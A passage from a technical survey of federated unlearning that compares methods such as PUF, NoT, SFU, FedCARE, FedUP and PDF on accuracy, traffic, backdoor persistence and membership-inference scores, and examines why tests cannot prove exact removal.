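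| | Further training only | 99.9% | 88.8% | 99% |
| | Ascent within a ball | 99.5% | 75.3% | 91% |
| | NoT | 99.4% | 72.0% | 83% |

On Caltech-101, NoT's accuracy on the removed data was within 2.5 points of a retrained model's, and it used less than half the traffic of retraining. On CIFAR-100, it used only 17% less traffic than retraining, and its accuracy on the removed data was 12 points too high.

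Mora and colleagues compared the three methods on ResNet-18 with ten clients. For each setting, they averaged ten runs, removing a different client in each run. Each cell gives the number of rounds and the accuracy on the removed client's data.

| Method | CIFAR-100, IID | CIFAR-100, non-IID | CIFAR-10, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.8% | 62.9% | 88.6% |
| Retraining | 200 rounds, 58.0% | 200 rounds, 33.5% | 200 rounds, 81.1% |
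| Ascent within a ball | 12.1 rounds, 72.8% | 7.0 rounds, 37.4% | 11.5 rounds, 84.3% |
| NoT | 6.5 rounds, 70.5% | 12.8 rounds, 43.3% | 16.9 rounds, 84.3% |
| PUF, special round | 4.1 rounds, 62.8% | 7.3 rounds, 35.0% | 10.4 rounds, 82.3% |
| PUF, ordinary round | 5.2 rounds, 62.4% | 8.0 rounds, 33.7% | 13.1 rounds, 82.2% |

PUF came closest to retraining in every case. All the methods ended within about a percentage point of the retrained model's accuracy on test images, because Mora and colleagues stopped each recovery when it first passed that level.

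That stopping rule explains much of the apparent speed. On CIFAR-100 with IID clients and ResNet-18, NoT needed 83% as many rounds as retraining in Khalil and colleagues' experiments and 3% as many in Mora and colleagues'. Khalil and colleagues' recovered models fit almost all of the remaining clients' records, while Mora and colleagues stopped at the first good test score and counted all 200 rounds for retraining. An operator could not apply this stopping rule, because it needs the test accuracy of a retrained model. Mora and colleagues also chose $\eta_u$ by comparing results with the retrained model, though they found that a range of values worked well.

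### Protecting what the other clients taught

Reversing a client's training can damage knowledge that all clients contributed. In the Caltech-101 experiment, gradient ascent within a ball cut accuracy on the retained data from almost 100% to 73%. The ball limits how far the model moves but not in which direction, so later methods restrict the direction instead.

*Subspace based Federated Unlearning* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2023) proposes SFU, which changes the model's weights only in ways that don't affect the layer outputs for the other clients' data. If a layer computes $Wx$, adding $D$ to its weights leaves the output for $x$ the same whenever $Dx = 0$. Suppose the remaining clients' inputs all point along (1, 0), and gradient ascent on the departing client's data suggests changing the weights by (0.3, −0.8). SFU drops the first entry and applies (0, −0.8). The output for (1, 0) stays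 the same, and the output for the departing client's input (1, 1) falls by 0.8. If the departing client also had an input of (2, 0), its output would not change, so SFU cannot remove influence along directions that the clients share.

The departing client sends its ascent update, and each remaining client sends the inputs that a sample of its records produces at every layer. The server finds the main directions of those inputs and removes them from the update. Li, Shen and colleagues have each client multiply its inputs by a random factor and call this differential privacy. For the first layer, however, the inputs are the records themselves, and multiplying an image by a single number only changes its brightness. In the journal version, Li, Shen and colleagues (2026) derive the protected directions from the remaining clients' gradients instead.

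SFU barely changed the accuracy of small networks. On MNIST, a convolutional network went from 99.31% to 99.29%. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet fell from 76.1% to 44.6% right after the removal, and ten recovery rounds brought it back to 76.8%. *Federated Unlearning with Gradient Descent and Conflict Mitigation* uses a similar restriction. Among the updates perpendicular to every remaining client's gradient, it uses the one closest to the departing client's reversed gradient, so the remaining clients must also compute gradients during the removal.

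FedCARE avoids this extra work by having the server make stand-in data. The server trains a generator, a small network that turns random numbers and a class label into an image that the global model assigns to that class. The departing client then calculates two gradients, $g_{tar}$ on its own data and $g_{ref}$ on the synthetic images. If following $g_{tar}$ would raise the loss on the synthetic images, the client removes the conflicting part:

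$$d = g_{tar} - \frac{\max(0, \langle g_{tar}, g_{ref}\rangle)}{\|g_{ref}\|^2}\, g_{ref},$$

where the angle brackets denote the inner product. With $g_{tar} = (3, 1)$ and $g_{ref} = (1, 1)$, the inner product is 4 and the result is (1, −1), which is perpendicular to $g_{ref}$.

On non-IID CIFAR-10, Li, Chu and colleagues measured 78.5% accuracy on the classes that the removed client held and 81.3% on the others, compared with 78.6% and 81.6% for retraining. However, the generator learns from the old model, so the method, like knowledge distillation, can preserve knowledge that only the removed client supplied.

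### What comes back during recovery

The recovery rounds can also restore what the first step removed. In an experiment with ten IID clients, Li, Shen and colleagues measured a planted backdoor immediately after removal and again after ten recovery rounds.

| Dataset and network | Plain gradient ascent: after removal / after recovery | SFU: after removal / after recovery | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
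| CIFAR-10, small network | 0.4% / 26.5% | 0% / 2.2% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 66.0% / 81.1% | 0% / 3.1% | 7.2% |
| CIFAR-100, small network | 1.4% / 51.4% | 0% / 14.4% | 0% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet | 6.7% / 61.9% | 0% / 0.9% | 0.8% |

None of the remaining clients had images with the trigger, so the backdoor cannot have come from their data and must have stayed in the model, hidden by the ascent but not erased. Li, Shen and colleagues explain that after plain ascent the model is still near the original one, and ordinary training easily leads back to it.

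Li, Chu and colleagues found the same in FedCARE, where ordinary federated averaging after the removal brought the backdoor's success rate to 45.8%. To prevent this, the remaining clients freeze all but the last layer, which turns features into class scores, and the server removes any part of the combined update that points back towards the old last layer. With both changes the backdoor's success rate stayed at 0%, but with freezing alone it rose to 20.7%. Freezing also cut the remaining clients' computation to under 3% of that for retraining, but any influence still in the frozen layers stays there. *Split Federated Unlearning* (2026) uses a softer version for models divided between clients and server. It shrinks the recovery gradients of parameters tied to the removed data and enlarges those of parameters tied to retained data. The paper describes the result as approximate.

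Some knowledge that returns after removal should return. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization* that knowledge the remaining data also support should stay, because removing it harms the clients with similar data, who would soon teach it to the model again. Only what the departing client alone contributed needs to be removed. In Khalil and colleagues' test of a small network on CIFAR-10, the retrained model still classified 83% of the removed images correctly. Wei and colleagues' argument doesn't excuse a returning backdoor, because no remaining client could have taught it. Their method resets parameters they consider redundant, because they believe these hold most of the memorised detail.

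### Filtering a model without changing it

*FedUP* (Nan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) avoids both damage and relearning by leaving every existing weight unchanged. The server inserts a small filter between the frozen feature extractor and the last layer. After a removal request, each remaining client clusters the features of its records and uploads the cluster averages with added noise. The server trains the filter to reproduce these averages and classify them correctly. Features unlike the averages should then not pass through intact. The method requires only this one exchange, with no recovery rounds.

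On CIFAR-10, FedUP took 6.3 seconds and 11.5 MB, compared with 936 seconds and 1,538 MB for retraining. Accuracy on retained data was 57% after FedUP and 58% after retraining. The removed client had trained on false labels, and both models reproduced those labels 3% of the time. The membership inference test gave a worse result on CIFAR-100, where the attack scored 0.69 after FedUP and 0.26 after retraining.

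Nan and colleagues present it as an advantage that removing the filter restores the original model. For an erasure request this is a serious weakness, because the operator still holds a model with all of the departed client's influence. The uploads also carry a privacy risk. For client removal, the number of clusters is 80% of the number of records, so most cluster averages describe a single record. The paper's noise calculation divides the effect of one record by the client's total number of records, which greatly understates that effect in a cluster of one.

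### When the departing client cannot or will not help

| Method | Work for the departing client | Work for the remaining clients | Stored beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascent within a ball | five passes over its data, one upload | ordinary training | its last local model |
| PUF | one ordinary round | ordinary training | nothing |
| SFU | ascent, one upload | one upload, then ordinary training | nothing |
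| FedCARE | ascent guided by synthetic images | training the last layer | nothing, though the server can reuse its generator |
| NoT | none | ordinary training | nothing |
| FedUP | none | one upload | nothing |

The first four methods fail if the client has already left or has deleted its data. Halimi and colleagues designed theirs for a few organisations, such as banks, and a bank that asks for removal has a reason to do the unlearning work before it leaves. A phone cannot do that work after its owner has deleted the app.

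A malicious client is harder to remove because taking part in the removal gives it influence over the new model. Under PUF with ten clients, the server gives the departing client's update 20 times its usual weight. In the two-client example, if B wants the model to end at 20, it sends −7.375 in the special round, and the server computes 5.25 + 14.75 = 20. Recovery would repair some of this, and the server could cap the length of the update. Under Halimi's method, the client supplies the entire new global model. An operator removing a known attacker therefore has to use NoT, FedUP or stored history.

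Mora and colleagues point out a drawback of NoT, which is that it produces the same altered model whichever client leaves, so removing that client's influence in particular depends entirely on the recovery training. Khalil and colleagues found that NoT removed a backdoor from a vision transformer as thoroughly as retraining did. But in Li, Chu and colleagues' test on ResNet-18 with non-IID clients, a backdoor still worked 38.6% of the time after NoT.

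### Where the saving comes from

Retraining from scratch also stores no client updates, so unlearning without stored history saves no storage by comparison. It reduces rounds and traffic only by accepting a weaker guarantee. In Halimi and colleagues' MNIST backdoor test, the reduction was about 11 of 17 rounds. Nobody has proved that the resulting model is close to the retrained one, and it lacks even the noise-based bounds described in the previous section.

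Removal without stored history saves the disk space that replay needs for client updates. In Mora and colleagues' experiments, which used ten clients, 200 rounds and a network of 11 million parameters, storing every client update would take about 88 GB.

PUF is faster than replay because it starts from the finished model. In Mora and colleagues' setting, FedEraser with $\Delta t = 2$ would need 100 rounds of traffic, while PUF needed 4 to 13. PUF's formal guarantee is no weaker, since FedEraser has no proven bound either. But FedEraser rebuilds from a model that the departing client never influenced, while methods that store no history have to remove that influence from a model that contains it. In Mora and colleagues' tests, a larger value of PUF's scaling factor $\eta_u$ brought accuracy on the removed data closer to the retrained model's but made the recovery longer.

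## What side-by-side tests show, and what they cannot show

Most of the figures so far come from researchers testing their own methods, each with a different network, number of clients and stopping rule. A few studies run several methods under one set-up, so their numbers are comparable within a study but not between studies. FedEraser's results in these studies range from nearly matching retraining to doing no better than guessing.

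### Eight methods and 64 clients

In the most recent comparison, *Not All Retained Clients Are Equal*, Nguyen and Pham (2026) tested eight methods against retraining. They used 64 clients, 16 of them in each training round, and removed one client that had trained on false labels. To simulate non-IID data, they divided each class of images unevenly among the clients. A parameter α controls the unevenness, which is strong at 0.1 and mild at 1.

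The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10. The attack score (AUC) is the chance that a membership attack ranks a removed record above one never used in training, so 50% is no better than guessing. The attack scores and computing figures are for α = 0.1.

| Method | Accuracy on remaining clients' data, α = 0.1 | Same, α = 1 | Attack score | Traffic (GB) | Computing (10¹⁵ operations) |
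|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 55.3% | 86.9% | 55.6% | 845 | 47.5 |
| FedEraser | 9.7% | 24.7% | 49.9% | 236 | 16.4 |
| FedRecovery | 37.1% | 46.8% | 55.2% | 215 | 16.0 |
| Exact-Fun | 23.1% | 52.4% | 50.1% | 423 | 27.7 |
| FUSED | 49.9% | 83.6% | 61.4% | 217 | 22.4 |
| FOUL | 52.1% | 82.7% | 60.7% | 329 | 38.5 |
| PDF | 54.5% | 82.8% | 54.8% | 259 | 19.3 |

FUSED trains small adapters that overwrite what the model learned from the removed client, and FOUL has the server resolve conflicts between gradients. In PDF, Nguyen and Pham's own method, the server keeps a running average of the direction of each client's last-layer updates during training. After an unlearning request, it picks the 25 remaining clients whose past updates agreed most with the shared model's and least with the removed client's. Only those clients then train, for 20 rounds.

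PDF comes closest to retraining at α = 0.1. Nguyen and Pham also credit it with scoring 0% on the removed client's mislabelled data, where they treat lower scores as better. But the retrained model scored 6.9%, so FUSED, at 6.1%, was much closer to it.

The traffic figures combine original training and removal. One exchange of this network with one client moves about 89 MB, so FedRecovery's 215 GB is consistent with 150 training rounds with 16 clients and no traffic for removal. By the same calculation, retraining used three to four times as many exchanges as the original training. If retraining had also sampled 16 clients per round, it would have moved about 215 GB. PDF's removal alone moves about 45 GB, which is still a large saving, but the published figure of 69% depends on a comparison with a form of retraining that used unusually heavy traffic.

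The same arithmetic may explain why FedEraser failed. Its removal transferred only 21 GB, about 15 rounds of exchanges. If the server saved one round in ten, the rebuilt model took about a tenth of the original steps. Exact-Fun's removal transferred 209 GB, almost as much as the whole of training, as expected when an entire client leaves.

### Storage goes unmeasured

Nguyen and Pham give only growth formulas for storage, not measurements. With the settings above, the formulas imply about 107 GB of saved updates for FedRecovery and Exact-Fun, 11 GB for FedEraser and little more than 1 MB for PDF's running averages.

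The three other comparisons below do not report storage. *FedQUIT* (2024), a paper on a distillation method, does list storage among the costs to evaluate, alongside computing and communication. In one comparison, the authors left FedEraser out of several tasks because they had not stored the history it needs.

### When the ranking changes

The ranking of the methods depends on how the data are divided. At α = 1, FUSED leads PDF and FOUL in the table, but at α = 0.1 it falls behind both. Exact-Fun beats FedRecovery on mildly uneven data but loses to it on strongly uneven data. FedRecovery came within three points of retraining on Fashion-MNIST with a small network at α = 0.1, but on CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18 it reached only 1% accuracy, which is chance level for 100 classes. Both the data and the network changed between these two tests, so the results do not show which caused the drop.

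*Lethe* (Chen and Shu, 2026) compared twelve methods with retraining on medical images, in tasks ranging from classifying blood cells to outlining polyps. Most classification tests divided the data among 20 clients with α = 0.1. On the blood-cell images, retraining reached 60.4% accuracy on the remaining clients' data, FedQUIT 61.4%, FedRecovery 61.5% and FedEraser 65.1%. Plain gradient ascent fell to 7.3%, and ascent within a ball to 17.7%. The methods that preserved accuracy did not differ reliably in a statistical test across four datasets.

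Chen and Shu conclude that the difficulty of the request matters more than the method. On one set of tissue images, the original model classified only 5% of the departing client's images correctly, and a retrained model 2%, so there was almost nothing to forget. Differences between methods were clearer when the server had to remove an entire class, or the only client that held a class.

FedQUIT and FUSED also fell behind retraining on a larger network. On abdominal scans, both came within 0.2 points of retraining with a small network of 0.88 million parameters. With ResNet-18, retraining reached 85.3%, FUSED 76.8% and FedQUIT 71.2%. BFU, a method based on Bayesian statistics, improved from 6.1% with the small network to 78.0% with ResNet-18. Chen and Shu write that their findings hold for ResNet-18, but these figures suggest that a tie on a small network is weak evidence of a tie on a larger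 one.

There is little evidence on removing more than one client. Chen and Shu found that the harm did not build up when three clients left one after another, but their tests with several departures covered only PUF and FedQUIT, too few methods for a ranking. *FUPareto* (2026) includes such cases, testing the removal of one client, five clients or a fifth of the clients from federations of 10, 20 or 50.

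On the four datasets that Chen and Shu timed, every method in *Lethe* except FedEraser ran at least 14 times faster than retraining. FedEraser ran at 0.6 to 1.1 times the speed of retraining, compared with about four times in its original paper. These times cover only the unlearning step.

### Clients with different datasets

All these tests split one dataset unevenly among clients. In *Federated Unlearning in the Wild*, Huang and colleagues gave clients different datasets with the same labels. For digits, three clients held MNIST images, three held photographs of house numbers and three held USPS postal digits. For objects, five of ten clients held small CIFAR images and five held larger ImageNet photographs. One client then asked to have its records of one class removed.

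Huang and colleagues compared three general approaches instead of named systems. In the first, the client deletes its records of one class and retrains; in the second, it trains on false labels for those records; in the third, the server switches off the neurons most active for that class. In the digit task, the client's accuracy on the class was 99.0% before removal. It fell to 97.9% with the first approach, 96.5% with the second and 0% with the third. Overall accuracy rose slightly with the first two and fell from 94.1% to 87.2% with the third.

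The other eight clients also hold the digit, so a model retrained from scratch would still recognise it. The 97.9% result therefore does not establish a failure to forget, although the paper interprets it as one. The paper's version of retraining involves only the client that requested removal, while the others keep the old model, so it cannot serve as the reference for exact removal. Switching off neurons gave 0% for all nine clients, including the eight that had not requested removal.

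Huang and colleagues' own method, FedCCCU, switches off only neurons that matter much more to the requesting client than to the others. In the nine-class object task, it reduced that client's accuracy on the class from 94.3% to 16.6%. It also reduced the accuracy on that class of a third client, which had made no request, from 94.1% to 20.5%. Without a full retraining to compare against, these tests cannot distinguish forgetting from damage. Huang and colleagues did not run a membership test or report time or traffic.

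### Three tests of the same models

Zhao, Yang and colleagues introduced a benchmark called OpenFederatedUnlearning in *Exploring Federated Unlearning* (2023). On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, they compared retraining, FedEraser, gradient ascent within a ball, fine-tuning and continued training. They do not state how many clients took part or how they divided the data. They also report no times, traffic or storage, although they recommend that removing a client take under one second.

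Accuracy barely distinguished the methods, which all came within 0.2 points of retraining on SVHN. Three tests of removal gave very different results for the same SVHN models. The marker score uses records that the model tends to get wrong, and a higher score suggests more forgetting.

| Model | Membership inference | Backdoor success | Marker score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.6% | 98.8% | 0.13 |
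| Retrained | 77.2% | 6.2% | 16.05 |
| FedEraser | 50.6% | 6.3% | 14.09 |
| Ascent within a ball | 51.9% | 6.3% | 2.43 |
| Fine-tuning | 53.7% | 97.7% | 0.03 |
| Continued training | 54.0% | 98.9% | 5.83 |

Fine-tuning passes the membership inference test, but the departed client's backdoor still works almost every time. Gradient ascent within a ball passes both tests, but its marker score is much closer to the original model's than to the retrained model's. A backdoor test can therefore detect a failed removal, but passing it shows only that the backdoor is gone.

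The retrained model has the worst membership score of the five removal methods, although it is the only one certainly trained without the removed records. Its 77.2% cannot reflect membership, so the score must come from something else, such as a difference between the client's images and the comparison images. *f-FUM* (2026) treats 50% as the ideal result of such a test, which would rank exact removal last here. Nguyen and Pham measure the gap from the retrained model's score, which is a better rule.

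The distance between a model's parameters and those of the retrained model is also unreliable as a test. On CIFAR-10, the original model was 140 units from the retrained one, and FedEraser's model was 136 units away. Two separately trained networks usually end up far apart, so the distance mostly reflects differences between training runs.

### Why a score near 50% settles little

Even a sound attack has trouble distinguishing exact from approximate removal. Suppose the departing client had 1,000 records. A tester mixes them with 1,000 records that nobody trained on, then uses the attack to predict which ones were in the model's training data.

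After retraining, the attack can only guess, so it is right half the time on average, and 95% of runs score between 47.8% and 52.2% by chance. If an approximate method removes the influence of all but ten records, and the attack always identifies those ten, the average score is 50.25%, with 95% of runs between 48.1% and 52.4%. A score of 50.3% is consistent with both methods, and retraining will often have the higher score. Telling them apart by their averages would take about 160 runs of each, even though the approximate method leaves ten people's records exposed.

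A stronger attack flags only the records it is most certain about. If it wrongly flags 1% of unseen records, it flags about ten removed records after retraining and about twenty after the approximate method, a difference that a single run would often reveal. Chen and Shu used an attack of this kind, which trains extra models to learn how confident a model should be about each record. Scores had stayed near chance with a simpler attack, but with the stronger one, scores on the blood-cell images were 57.2% for FedRecovery and 55.7% for FedEraser.

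Stronger attacks have limits too. On the tissue images, where there was little to forget, every method tested scored between 49.8% and 50.3%. In a version of the attack with eight reference models, the retrained blood-cell model scored 48% and FedQUIT 49%. On a set of questions about radiology images, the same attack, with its threshold at 1%, flagged 7% of the removed records after retraining and 2% after FedEraser, so an operator who trusted that result would prefer the approximate model to the retrained one.

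A useless model can also pass. In Nguyen and Pham's table, FedEraser scored 49.9%, but its model classified images no better than chance. A high score is more informative if the retrained model's score is low. In Chen and Shu's polyp-outlining task, removal barely changed the quality of the outlines, but the attack, calibrated against retraining, scored 77% on FedRecovery's model.

Average accuracy over a departing client's data can hide a failure to unlearn the records that most need removing. Wei and colleagues score each of the client's records by how much more often models classify it correctly when that client takes part in training, then compare methods separately on the highest-scoring records. With non-IID CIFAR-100, the FedOSD method's accuracy on all of the client's data was within 0.3 points of the retrained model's. On the top 5% of records, FedOSD classified 56.1% correctly,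 compared with 21.7% for retraining.

The retrained models varied by about nine points on that group. The test also picks records on which retrained models do badly, so a fresh retraining might score higher than 21.7%. Even so, a 34-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The test requires several retrained models, so it suits researchers better than operators trying to avoid retraining.

Removal is harder to detect when client data are IID, because the model can learn nearly everything the departing client contributed from the remaining clients. Retraining without one of 100 similar clients removes 1% of the data, and the resulting change in the model may be smaller than the difference between two training runs on identical data. Testing how quickly the model relearns the removed data has a similar weakness. Chen and Shu found that three passes of training restored a removed class even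 after full retraining, because the features learned from other classes were still useful.

### Exactness belongs to the procedure

Even a perfect test would have only one finished model to examine. In the two-client example, a server that retrains on A gets 1.75. Another server could always subtract 3.5 from the joint model, 5.25, and also get 1.75. No test of the published model can tell which method produced it, but the second would give a wrong answer if A or B held different data.

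Conversely, training on different sets of clients can produce the same model. If client C's data favour 2, as A's do, then A and C together reach 1.75, the same as A alone, so nobody can tell from the model whether C took part. *Forgetting to Witness*, by Wang and colleagues, reports both parts of this argument from earlier research. Because including or excluding particular records can leave the parameters unchanged, some researchers define unlearning by the algorithm rather than by the parameters it produces.

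The same idea explains how FATS can remove a client exactly without changing the model. The removal is exact because of what the server would have done if it had picked that client.

A departing client may reply that the procedure is the operator's business, and that what matters is what someone could extract from the model. The survey *Federated Unlearning* defines removal in this spirit. If $g$ is any function an attacker might apply to a model, $w^{\bar u}$ the unlearned model and $w^r$ the retrained one, then the two are indistinguishable if

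$$\mathrm{KL}\big(g(w^{\bar u}),\, g(w^r)\big) = 0 ,$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The condition has to hold for every $g$, whereas each test tries only one. Fine-tuning on SVHN would look acceptable if $g$ were the membership attack and would fail if $g$ were the backdoor trigger.

Exact removal does not stop someone who holds both the old and new models from reconstructing a deleted record, as Bertran and colleagues showed, while a model produced by approximate unlearning may leak nothing useful. But extraction tests cover only known attacks, and copies of a published model can still exist when new attacks appear. A certificate with a small $\epsilon$ addresses this problem better than any test because it limits all attacks, including future ones.

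### Checking a removal from outside

A departing client usually sees only the new model. Under one proposal, the client plants a backdoor or watermark in its own data before training and later checks whether it still works. Wang and colleagues point out that the result depends on which records carry the mark, and that a vanished backdoor does not prove that the model has forgotten the rest of those records. The client also has to damage the shared model slightly before it knows that it will leave.

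Zhao, Yang and colleagues describe harmless markers for checking unlearning. The client chooses records that only it holds and whose loss varied most from round to round, then checks whether the new model performs worse on them. This needs no planted trigger, but the client must have recorded its losses during training. Without a retrained model for comparison, the client also cannot know how much worse the new model should perform.

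Wang and colleagues propose Skyeye, which tests unlearning by trying to recover the deleted data from the model. It trains a generator with the unlearned model as a guide, then compares the generated images with the deleted ones. A close match counts as failed unlearning. However, if the deleted images were handwritten 7s and other clients also held 7s, a model retrained without the deleted images would still guide the generator to similar 7s. A poor match is also weak evidence of removal, because the generator may have trained badly.

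Other checks cover the unlearning procedure. An auditor with the remaining clients' matrices could recompute a ridge head and check that it matches the published one up to rounding error, though the matrices can expose records. The gradient certificate for strongly convex models also allows an outside check, and trusted hardware could prove that a retraining program left out the departing client's upload.

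None of these checks can show whether an operator kept a copy of the old model. Even if the operator proves that it produced the new model correctly, nothing in the new model would reveal that the old one still exists.
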